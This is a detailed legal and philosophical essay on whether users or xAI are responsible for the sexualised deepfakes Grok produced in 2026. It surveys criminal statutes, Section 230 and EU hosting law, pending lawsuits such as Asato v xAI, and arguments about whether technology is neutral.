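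Someone who makes a forgery of an adult and shows it to nobody does not break this law, but uploading the same file could bring two years in prison. Musk's claim of "same consequences" is therefore false under this law for forgeries that are kept private.

It is less clear whether a user who makes a request through Grok's public account publishes the resulting picture. The user knows that a picture will appear under the photograph, but Grok's account posts it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act defines neither "knowingly" nor "publish". A prosecutor would want the court to accept a comparison much like Musk's, treating the public prompt as the upload. The defence would answer that a person can't knowingly publish a picture that does not yet exist. The prosecutor seems to have the stronger argument where the request was explicit and the result matched it, but the Act's wording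 doesn't settle the question.

Many of the January pictures may fall outside the Act. Its definition of an intimate image covers sexually explicit conduct and certain kinds of nudity, so a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini would probably not qualify. DiResta and Szóka also think the bikini images of a 14-year-old actress probably don't meet the legal definition of CSAM. Musk's warning was about "illegal content", but much of what people objected to may not have been illegal in the United States, whether uploaded or generated.

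### Children's images in US federal law

The legal treatment of explicit images of children depends on whether a real child is involved. Federal law bans sexually explicit images altered from photographs of real children. DiResta and Szóka report that several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment does not protect making these images, because they harm the children shown. The comparison between generated and uploaded content works well here, since both the person who makes such an image and the person who uploads it commit serious crimes.

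Images of children who do not exist have more protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban them outright. Congress can still ban obscene ones, a narrow category of patently offensive sexual material without serious value. Under a 1969 decision, however, the government can't punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home.

A Wisconsin case has tested how these rules apply to AI. Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of invented children, allegedly made with the image generator Stable Diffusion on a laptop, and with transferring some to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld that dismissal on 25 August 2026, in an opinion that LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces. The government argued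 that offenders may use such images to groom children and that the images are increasingly difficult to distinguish from those of real children. The judges had misgivings about the result but considered themselves bound because the Supreme Court had rejected the same arguments in 2002. Two of the three added that they would welcome the Supreme Court's guidance.

The other charges remain, and no court has convicted Anderegg of them. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the trial judge declined to extend the protection for possession to production. A person could therefore commit a crime by generating an image that they may lawfully keep at home.

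A Grok user would probably get less help from this ruling than someone running a model at home. Grok's images travel to the user from xAI's servers, and the Supreme Court has let the government punish people for importing or transporting obscene material even for private use. The prosecutors in Anderegg's case conceded that the possession charge rested only on possession at home. Prosecutors could charge a Grok user with receipt, the offence the jury convicted Seaton of.

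Even where generating and uploading content are both crimes, the penalties can differ. *The ENFORCE Act*, by the child-protection organisation Thorn, supports a bill that would align sentencing for generated child obscenity with sentencing for other child sexual abuse material. The bill would require offenders to register as sex offenders and accept supervision after prison, and would remove the time limit for prosecution.

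### American states and India

State laws often go further than federal law on private creation, but the available counts measure different things. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) cites a count of 28 states that had banned the creation of AI-generated CSAM by January 2026. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counts 46 states with laws on creating or distributing sexual deepfakes, including states that punish only distribution. Only 18 of the 46 had passed laws covering both CSAM and adults' intimate images. According to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, many states now apply their CSAM laws even when no real child was involved. Those laws must still satisfy the First Amendment, so some prosecutions over invented children could fail.

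Indian law draws a similar line between adults and children. The obscenity sections of the Information Technology Act punish publishing or transmitting obscene material, while the section on children also covers creating digital images. Storyboard18 reports that the government's January order to X was broader, covering accounts involved in creating the offending content as well as those spreading it. A user could therefore lose an account for creating a picture even if doing so was not a crime under the obscenity sections.

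| Place and material | Creating it in private | Sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, intimate image of an adult | Offence since February 2026, as is requesting it | Offence since January 2024 |
| England and Wales, sexual image of a child | Offence | Offence |
| US federal law, intimate image of an adult | No offence under the Take It Down Act | Offence since May 2025, with further conditions |
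| US federal law, explicit image altered from a real child's photograph | Offence | Offence |
| US federal law, obscene image of an invented child | Offence to produce, though the Seventh Circuit protects possession at home | Offence |
| India, obscene image of an adult | No offence under the obscenity sections | Offence |
| India, obscene image of a child | Offence | Offence |

### "The AI made it"

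Musk's comparison does show that a user who typed the request, or chose the photograph and pressed the button, can't sensibly blame the machine for the picture. None of the statutes above exempts people who used AI, and several expressly mention computer-generated images. If that excuse worked, anyone could escape responsibility by having software do the last step.

The warning may also have deterred some people. But deterrence depends on whether users expect to be caught, and the evidence on that is discouraging. NBC News found 36 US criminal cases over three years that involved or mentioned AI-generated CSAM, a tiny fraction of the reports of such material. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) covers the first conviction under the Take It Down Act, that of an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026, and quotes experts who say such prosecutions are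 getting harder.

404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that the Ohio man received 15 years, but his crimes also included cyberstalking and threats, and some of the images were real. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI* describes a defendant who had also distributed real CSAM. Neither sentence is a good guide to what a court would impose for generated images alone.

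### How often Grok users face charges

The best available figures come from xAI. In a July 2026 lawsuit against one of its users, xAI stated that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, leading to at least 244 arrests. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* stresses that these are xAI's own figures.

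That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. One person can prompt many reports, and police may take months to act on them, so this ratio does not measure a user's chance of arrest. Those arrested may also not be charged or convicted. Still, the figures show that Musk's warning is more than a bluff, because some Grok users have been arrested.

Several individual cases are public, but all are still allegations. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that authorities in South Carolina arrested the user xAI sued and three other men on child-exploitation charges. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County man accused of creating child porn using X’s AI chatbot* (2026) covers a June arrest in Pennsylvania, and Tech Times UK's *Mall Worker Used Grok AI To Turn Photo of Teenage Girl* (2026) covers an October arrest in the same state. An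 Arkansas photographer faces more than 200 charges, according to OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026).

All of these cases concern children. Most of the people Grok digitally undressed in January were women, and the users who requested those images seem to have faced a much lower risk of prosecution.

Whether a user faces consequences also depends on how much the developer tells the police. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm suing xAI for people depicted in such images, alleges that by early 2026 the National Center had found 90% of xAI's reports useless to investigators because xAI left out the information needed to trace the user. The lawsuit that Techdirt quotes alleges that in one case xAI reported only the original, innocent photograph and did not answer when police asked for the generated images. No court has ruled on either allegation. xAI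 has told Senator Chuck Grassley that its reports now include the internet addresses that help police locate a user, and names, email addresses and phone numbers where it has them.

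## Whether the developer is a host, a toolmaker or the maker of the content

A criminal case against the user does not settle what role xAI played when Grok produced the picture. The law might treat the company as a host, a toolmaker or the maker of the content, with quite different results.

The developer could be treated as a host, as X is when somebody posts a holiday photograph. European law protects a host until it learns that particular material is illegal, after which the host is expected to act. American law protects hosts from most civil claims even after a complaint, although the Take It Down Act now requires platforms to remove a reported intimate image within 48 hours.

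A toolmaker, such as a camera manufacturer, is responsible for its product's design but not for every picture its customers take. Somebody who sues a toolmaker usually has to show that the design was defective or careless and that this led to the harm.

The maker of content is responsible for the content itself. If a newspaper prints a libel, the person libelled can sue over the words without having to show that the printing press was faulty.

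The choice between these roles matters most when the developer has been careful. Suppose a developer has fitted good safeguards, a user gets round them to make an abusive picture, and nobody has reported it yet. As a host, the developer would not be liable, because it did not know about the picture. As a toolmaker, it would probably not be liable either, because the design was reasonable. As the maker of the picture, it might well be liable, because the picture is just as abusive however careful the developer was.

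In the two comparisons that began the Grok dispute, xAI is a toolmaker (DogeDesigner's pen) and something like a host (Musk's reply about uploading), but in neither is it the maker of the content. One company can have several roles, though, even for one picture. When a user tagged Grok under a woman's photograph in January, X was hosting the original, xAI had built the tool that altered it, and Grok's account posted the result.

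### Section 230 and its definition of a content provider

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

xAI has a defence if the user alone created a Grok image, because it was then passing on somebody else's information. The defence fails if xAI created the image even in part.

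Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California courts hearing most of the Grok suits, limits the intellectual property exception to claims under federal law. A woman who sues in those courts under California's law on the use of her likeness therefore can't rely on that exception.

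The leading test of who counts as a creator comes from the same appeals court's 2008 decision in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. The website matched people looking for housemates. Before using it, they had to choose from menus to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to say what they wanted in a housemate. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for those questions, or for searches that it filtered by the answers, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. It did protect the site for a blank box headed "Additional Comments", where some users had written discriminatory remarks of their own. (Roommates.com won in the end, because the court held in 2012 that the housing laws do not cover the choice of a housemate.)

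Both sides of the argument over Grok can cite the Roommates.com case. A prompt box resembles the site's comments box because it is blank, it accepts any request and the user supplies the abusive idea. But Roommates.com published the words its users typed, while Grok publishes a picture that the user did not make, and the picture is what injures the woman in it. A preset such as "spicy" is closer to the site's menus, because the developer wrote the option.

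### Arguments over generated output

The best precedent for a developer is probably *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google*, a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Dishonest locksmiths had given false locations, which Google's software turned into pins on a map. The court held that Section 230 protected Google even though Google had made the pins, because it had applied a neutral process to information from others. A developer could likewise argue that its model is a neutral process that turns a user's words into a picture.

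That comparison seems strained. A pin shows the location the locksmith had already given, whereas "Put her in a bikini" specifies almost nothing about the finished picture, and the model has to supply the body, the pose and the light. John Bergmayer, a public interest group lawyer quoted by Salvaggio, calls the output "new information". Salvaggio goes further and says xAI is arguably a co-developer of some images because it labelled them unsafe for work when it could have blocked them. That argument is weaker, because labelling other people's material is the kind of moderation that Section 230 was meant to encourage.

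There is also a policy argument for protecting developers. If they faced a lawsuit over every output, they might refuse many lawful requests, just as hosts might have deleted lawful posts without protection from Congress. The counterargument is that developers can train their own models, whereas hosts receive material they did not choose. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-written text would fall outside the statute, but the Court did not rule on this.

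The legal scholar Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify liability where a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets round them. That is a sensible view of blame, but it fits the law on toolmakers much better than the wording of Section 230, under which protection depends on who created the content and there is no mention of how carefully anyone acted. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and its user as "some kind of co-creators", though according to Reason it is unclear how Section 230 would apply to them.

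### What American courts have ruled so far

In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that no court had yet ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content. Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, thought it far from certain that the controversy over the Grok images would settle the question.

The closest rulings, from March 2026, concerned Facebook ads that fraudsters had used to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks before selling them. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two of the resulting suits. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the court rejected the Section 230 defence because Facebook's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. The defence succeeded in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs had complained about how Facebook's algorithms spread the ads.

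Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes an earlier case that fits this pattern. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a California federal court held in December 2024 that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. So far, a company that used AI to sort or remove other people's content has kept its protection, while one whose AI allegedly helped write the content has lost it. Grok's pictures are plainly closer to the second case, because if rewriting part of an advertisement is enough to lose protection, generating a whole image should be too.

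*Bouck* is weak support, though, because the ruling came at an early stage, when the court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and it does not bind other courts. In June, the court dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the plaintiffs' claims. Even without Section 230 protection, a company is liable only if the claimant proves a legal wrong.

Rulings are scarce partly because both sides have avoided the question. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely connected him with embezzlement, OpenAI did not invoke Section 230 and won on ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* attributes this to caution, because a bad ruling could have left OpenAI without protection in later cases. Plaintiffs have avoided the question by arguing that the chatbot is a defective product.

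Grok's account on X is a harder case because one corporate group both generates and distributes the content. X Corp. could argue that it merely hosts what the account posts. That argument might protect X Corp., but only by treating xAI as the other information content provider, a role xAI would want to avoid.

### The European hosting exemption

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a service from liability for information it stores that was "provided by a recipient of the service". The host keeps this protection as long as it does not actually know of the illegal content, or acts quickly once it does. In a claim for damages, the host can also lose protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

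A photograph that a user uploads for editing fits this description, but the edited version fits poorly because the user did not provide it. Under the Act's preamble, the exemption also does not cover information that comes from the service itself, or a service whose active role gives it knowledge of the information or control over it.

A developer could argue that generation is automatic and that nobody at the company sees the picture. In *Google France* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that a service can keep the hosting exemption if its role is merely technical, automatic and passive. But the Court also said that Google's role in drafting the message beside an advertising link would be relevant. Automation seems to help a company much less when its software composes a message than when it processes somebody else's.

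Notice and removal also work badly for a generator. A host that receives a complaint can delete the file. But if a developer deletes a generated picture, the next user who types the same request gets a new one, because the deletion doesn't change the system that produced it.

The hosting exemption now matters less in cases about personal data. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, someone had placed a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, using a woman's photographs to present her as offering sexual services. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace's operator was responsible under data protection law alongside the person who placed the advertisement, even though the operator had not written it. The Court also held that the operator could not use the hosting exemption to escape its data protection duties.

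### *Asato v xAI*

Data protection is also half of the main British case. Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament, criticised Grok's images in early January, and users then prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her too. She sued xAI in the High Court in London on 3 June 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, describes the case as a dispute over whether the author of the images is the user or the company that built Grok.

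Asato is suing xAI for misuse of private information, the English civil wrong that covers intrusive publication, and under data protection law. She names xAI as the "controller" under that law, the body that decides why and how personal data is processed. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that she holds xAI responsible both for how it designed, trained and instructed Grok and for the images that Grok published. She is therefore suing xAI as both the toolmaker and the maker of the content. The provisions she cites include Article 25 of the UK's data protection regulation, which requires a controller to build data protection into a system's design and default settings.

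Her evidence on design centres on Grok's standing instructions. According to JURIST, her lawyers allege that under these the model had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent", and that xAI had weakened earlier filters. An American complaint against xAI quotes more of the first instruction, which applies only where nothing else is specified, so xAI may have set restrictions elsewhere. The instruction still suggests that permission was the default and that somebody at xAI had written that default.

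Asato alleges that users obtained a video, built from one of her television interviews, that showed a sexual assault, and that it included elements nobody had requested. If she proves that, the user can't be the only maker of those elements.

xAI's written defence, dated 29 October 2026, denies liability on both grounds. Claims Journal's *Musk’s SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker’s Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) quotes its argument on data protection that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". xAI also said that it had removed the images that broke its terms, including the video. As for the images it left up, it argued that sensible viewers would recognise them as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so that Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

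Asato replied in November that xAI "wants to have it both ways". By her account, the company admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details of its own, pulled in images from across the internet and published the results from an account it controls. This is a claimant's summary of xAI's case, and no court has made findings about it.

As far as anyone has shown, xAI is right that it did not determine the prompts, but that may not matter much. A company can decide why and how to process people's photographs without choosing the words its customers type, as the operator in *Russmedia* had done. (New EU judgments no longer bind British courts, but the UK kept the EU's definition of a controller.) If xAI did add details to the requests, its argument is weaker still, because it would have determined part of the content.

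The argument about fiction is that obviously fake pictures breach nobody's privacy. If that is right, the users who requested them have not breached it either, so the argument does not shift responsibility from xAI to its users.

Moosavian (2026), in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets*, points out that this English tort protects private information whether it is true or false, as the Supreme Court has confirmed. In *P v Quigley* (2008), a court stopped the online publication of a novella that put a thinly disguised couple into sexual scenes. Courts have generally treated pictures as more intrusive than words, so it would be odd to protect people from the novella but not from an equivalent image.

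Moosavian also relies on deepfakes being able to mislead viewers, and that part of the argument fails if xAI is right that nobody would take these images for real. The novella is a better reply to xAI, since readers know that novellas are fiction. The court will still have to extend the tort to give Asato what she wants. English judges have repeatedly denied that people have a general right to control their own image, and Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* (2026) notes that neither of Asato's two grounds had been tested on the output of generative AI. Data protection may be the easier route, because a false picture of an identifiable woman is still data about her.

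Asato wants damages and an order that xAI delete every copy of the images and take "effective and permanent technical measures" against new ones. xAI says she is not entitled to the order. The case has not reached trial.

### The American class action

A South Carolina woman sued xAI in the US federal court in San José on 23 January 2026. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) recounts that she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to remove the image, but she kept reporting it several times a day, and X took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it.

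She seeks to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok has depicted in sexualised or revealing deepfakes without their consent. Her claims for defective design, negligence and public nuisance treat xAI as a toolmaker. The complaint alleges that xAI omitted or badly implemented each of the usual safeguards, from filtering the training data to checking finished images.

In her other claims, she argues that xAI itself used her picture. California law lets people recover at least $750, plus profits, from anyone who knowingly uses their likeness to sell something without permission. She argues that xAI used the women's likenesses to sell Grok, and points out that from 8 January Grok answered requests for images with a link to buy a subscription.

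These claims look harder to win than the design claims. Selling the ability to alter photographs is not quite the same as using one woman's face in an advertisement, and xAI may not have known that this woman existed when its software altered her picture. Grok also made the picture five days before the paywall, a problem the complaint tries to address by describing the earlier period as a kind of free trial.

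The case now has four plaintiffs, all suing under pseudonyms. One is a man who had posted a shirtless photograph. Another does not appear to use X, and alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes xAI's procedural response. xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the suit during related criminal proceedings and to transfer it to Texas, where X's terms have required users to sue since November 2024. It also tried and failed to overturn the order allowing pseudonyms.

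xAI said that the three X users had accepted the terms because each had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of changes and then kept using the account. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. They added that the man had joined in 2009, under terms that did not bind him to later revisions.

In late September the judge refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The case therefore continues in California, but the ruling does not decide whether Grok was defective, whether Section 230 applies or who made the pictures.

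### Individual suits and other class actions

By contrast, an individual suit in New York, which appears to be Ashley St. Clair's, faces transfer to Texas. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the transfer and in July refused to suspend it while the plaintiff challenged it in a higher court. The same company can therefore face similar claims in different courts, and the first ruling on authorship may depend partly on where a plaintiff sued.

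Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, has made the most direct case for treating xAI as the maker of the content. She sued xAI and X Corp. in California on 18 November 2026 over sexualised images that Grok allegedly posted under a photograph of her, including some with her hijab removed. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the central sentence of her complaint: "A user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself."

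That sentence is correct, just as a commission for a drawing is not the drawing, but it does not by itself prove that the company made the picture. Someone could accept it and say that the software made the picture, not any person or company. Stronger evidence for Al-Khatahtbeh is that the pictures appeared on the Grok account. She also brings a claim under a California statute on sexually explicit material made by digital alteration, which allows damages of up to $250,000 per violation if the defendant acted with malice.

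Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March, alleging that Grok made sexual images from photographs of them as children. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, saw the suit as a possible test of Section 230. Lieff Cabraser announced an amended class action over such images that also names Stability AI, the British company behind Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs allege that Stability released, without adequate safeguards, models trained on abusive material, and that other companies built "nudify" apps on those models.

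If those allegations are right, Stability's position differs from xAI's. A company that releases a model for others to run doesn't receive the prompt, generate the picture on its own computers or post it. It is hard to call such a company the maker of a picture that someone else's app produced, so a claim against it has to rest mainly on how it trained and released the model.

### How European courts have chosen between user and provider

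AI companies have already blamed users in European courts, mostly in cases unrelated to intimate images. The Regional Court in Munich addressed this argument most fully in *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, complained that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI argued that users were responsible because ChatGPT produced the lyrics only in response to their prompts.

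The court held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple requests for the lyrics and the models supplied the words. OpenAI had also chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture. The court relied on the simplicity of the prompts, so the answer could be different where a user works hard to extract something. The judgment was not final when the court gave it, as OpenAI could appeal.

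A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photograph agency, largely lost. It had dropped its claim that Stability infringed copyright by training Stable Diffusion, and the judge rejected the argument that the model was an infringing copy. Getty won a narrow trade mark claim because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with Getty's or its subsidiary's watermark on them.

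Stability argued that users controlled what the model produced. The judge rejected this argument for the watermarks, because Stability controlled the training data and could have filtered watermarked pictures out of it. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point, which does not affect this reasoning.

In the Hamburg case, Grok's account on X had wrongly stated that Campact, a German campaign group, received public money. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* records that Campact learned of this because the exchange was publicly visible. On 23 September 2025 the Regional Court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because it had appeared on xAI's account, regardless of how the model had produced it. An interim order is provisional, and courts grant one after a quicker review of the evidence than at trial.

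All three facts that mattered in these cases were true of Grok's January images on X: most of the prompts were simple, xAI controlled the training, and the pictures appeared on Grok's account. The standalone app did not publish pictures automatically, so the Hamburg reasoning would not apply to it, but the Munich reasoning still might.

However, nobody who used Stable Diffusion wanted a watermark, and the false statement about Campact was a mistake in an answer, so neither court had to deal with a user who had set out to cause the harm. The Munich case comes closer because users did ask for the lyrics, but asking for song lyrics is fairly innocent. A court can more easily hold the provider responsible in such a case than when the user is an obvious wrongdoer, such as someone who asks Grok to undress a colleague.

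Offlimits (2026), a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse, summoned X's American and Irish companies in February in proceedings over Grok. The following month an Amsterdam court imposed a ban in the Netherlands, which JURIST lists among the actions over Grok's image tools. A ban addressed to a company makes sense only if the company can control how its tool responds to users' requests for images. The court need not call the company the maker of those images, because a toolmaker that still runs its tool can also change it.

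## Whether the user's free choice relieves the developer

A toolmaker facing any of these claims can reply that somebody else chose to misuse the tool. DogeDesigner, the X user whose post Musk answered on 3 January, gave a simple version of that reply, writing that blaming Grok for inappropriate images was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". DogeDesigner argued that the person holding the pen decides what gets written, and that Grok "works the same way". BestMediaInfo's *Grok users creating illegal content will face consequences says Musk* (2026) reproduces the post in full.

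Some outlets wrongly credit Musk with this comparison. His reply was about uploading and did not mention pens. VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* (2026) makes the mistake easy because it summarises both posts and then uses "according to him" ambiguously.

Spelled out, the pen argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A tool has no will.
2. What a tool produces depends on the person using it.
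3. Whoever decides the result is alone responsible for it.
4. So a person who uses Grok is alone responsible for what it produces.

DogeDesigner never stated the third step, and the post's wording is too weak to support the conclusion. DogeDesigner wrote that what you get from Grok "depends a lot on what you put in", so other factors could matter too.

### Tools without a will

Even if Grok has no will and so is not to blame, the critics were mostly blaming xAI, whose staff can make decisions. The pen comparison leaves out the company that made the pen. The omission is natural for pens, because a pen manufacturer has so little influence over what people write.

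The philosopher Joseph Pitt gives a more developed version of the idea in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). Philosophers rarely defend the neutrality of technology explicitly, and Heyndels names Pitt as a clear exception. Pitt holds that artefacts do not contain values. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt as arguing that the claim that an artefact contains values is trivial unless those values can be identified from the artefact itself, and that they can't be.

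Pitt's example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The planner Robert Moses allegedly built them low to keep out buses and the Black New Yorkers who relied on them to reach the beach. (Historians dispute the story.) Pitt asks where on the blueprint anyone can see the racism. The blueprint gives the height of the bridge among many other numbers, and none of them looks like a value. Pitt concludes that machines don't make people do anything, so "You can't blame the machine".

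Miller replies that a value can be present without being easy to spot. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and they work partly because most passers-by never notice what they are for. An investigator can still find out by asking why the bars are there. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

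The test was written for material objects, but it extends fairly naturally to software. Grok's "spicy" preset seems to pass it, since it is hard to think of another use for the preset besides making suggestive or sexual material. The "Edit Image" button does not, because people can use it to remove a lamp post from a holiday photograph. The preset's result shows that xAI wanted Grok to make sexual material, but not that xAI wanted it to make such material of real people without their consent.

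The outcome of this debate matters little for the question of responsibility. Even if Pitt is right that only people have values, the engineers who design a tool are people, and he accepts that they weigh considerations such as cost and safety when they choose a design. He calls this point trivial because all human decisions involve values, but it is all a critic of xAI needs. The critic can accept that Grok is neutral and still say that the people who configured it made a bad decision.

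The thesis that technology is neutral appeals to inventors because it "seems to absolve them of responsibility", according to an essay from IEET, a technology ethics institute. Miller observes that arms companies use it to avoid blame for what their weapons do. Pitt had the opposite worry, that users would evade responsibility by blaming their tools. Neither excuse follows from the thesis, because it is about artefacts and leaves open how to divide blame among people.

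### What the user leaves to the model

The second step of the pen argument, that the result depends on the user, has considerable merit. Grok produces nothing until someone prompts it, and people who ask for pictures of gardens get pictures of gardens.

But a writer can write the same sentence with any brand of pen, whereas the Reuters prompts usually worked in Grok and never worked in its rivals.

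A pen also adds no content. Somebody drawing a neighbour in a bikini has to draw every line, whereas a Grok user can type a few words and have the model generate the rest. Ari Waldman, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026), says that the company creates new material, so the result is "not mere instruction by the user". In Waldman's view, all the parties can be liable, and holding one liable does not protect the others.

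Grok invents a body that was not in the photograph. A defender of the camera analogy might answer that a camera also fills in details its user never specified, such as every leaf on a tree, but those leaves were in front of the camera.

Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* (2026) reports that Musk attributed Grok's refusals of illegal requests to its "operating principle" of obeying local law. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the pen analogy, since nobody expects a pen to refuse anything. If Grok refuses illegal requests, somebody at xAI has decided which requests those are and how reliably Grok should detect them.

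Grok can refuse requests without having a will, just as a car that won't start until the driver presses the brake is still a tool. But the manufacturer chose when the car would start, and xAI chose which kinds of request would succeed. An image that Grok produces on request therefore depends on the user's decision to ask and on xAI's decision to allow requests of that kind, so "whoever decides the result" describes both the user and xAI.

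### When another person's free act breaks the chain

The claim that only the user or the developer can be responsible, not both, has a serious legal idea behind it. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that lawyers, like everyone else, ordinarily stop tracing the causes of harm when they reach a person's free, deliberate and informed act intended to cause it.

In one of their examples, someone drops a lit cigarette in the bracken, and the flames are about to die out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them. Most people would say that the stranger caused the forest fire. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, they would say that the smoker caused it. The smoker did the same thing in both versions, so the difference is the stranger's choice to revive the flames.

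There are good reasons for such a rule. People could hardly sell matches, rent out rooms or teach chemistry if they had to answer for everything others freely did afterwards. The rule also treats wrongdoers as people who make choices. If a man uses xAI's image tool to undress a colleague in a photograph, describing his act as merely an effect of the product's design would let him off too lightly.

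The rule applies only if the act was free and informed with respect to the harm. It does not relieve the developer of responsibility for nudity that the user never requested, but the explicit requests users made in January seem similar to the petrol example.

However, the smoker had finished with the cigarette before the stranger arrived, whereas xAI was still running Grok when the requests came in, and its servers produced each picture after the user had typed the request. The company could have changed the settings at any time, and by leaving Grok running it continued to supply the pictures, even if, as a defender could say, all the human decisions at xAI came earlier and the rest was automatic. The comparison with the smoker is much closer for a developer that releases a model for people to run on their own computers and has no further control over it.

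The rule has limits even where somebody's act is free and informed. The most familiar is foreseeability, but that can't be enough on its own, since every knife manufacturer can foresee that somebody will use a knife to stab someone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American case law, sets a narrower limit. If the likelihood of another person's act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent, that act does not relieve the defendant, even when it is a crime. This seems right. If releasing an editor for strangers' photographs without proper safeguards is careless because people will use it to make nude images of them, it would make little sense for that use to relieve the developer of liability.

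Someone who has a duty to guard against an act can also be liable when another person freely commits it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole the householder's jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable for the theft, even though the thief had acted freely, because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. The decorator had a contract with the householder, but the women in Grok's pictures often had no dealings with xAI, so a court would first have to find that xAI owed them a duty.

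Someone who encourages an act can't easily disown it. Axios notes that Musk was promoting Grok's abilities and its reportedly record traffic while warning users that they would be held to account. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini surely encouraged people to put others in bikinis, but choosing to share a picture of oneself is very different from telling people to do it to strangers. The evidence of encouragement is therefore weaker than the evidence that the misuse was foreseeable, at least for the first days of January.

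### New York's attempt to write the rule down

Legislators rarely write this principle into AI statutes. An exception is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025. It covered only harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to involve either certain weapons or criminal conduct by an AI model acting without meaningful human intervention, so the bill would not have covered the Grok images.

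Under the bill, harm that "an intervening human actor" inflicted did not count as the result of a developer's activities unless three conditions were all met:

- The developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

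The bill did not specify whether to judge what is "probable" for one user or for all users together, and for a rare but catastrophic misuse the answer could decide the case. Suppose that one user in ten million would try to make a nerve agent with a model's help. Any given user is very unlikely to try, but among 500 million users there would be about 50 attempts.

The first version of the bill, from March 2025, was less favourable to developers. Its test was only whether the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict the harm. It would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the Act onto users, a provision missing from the June text.

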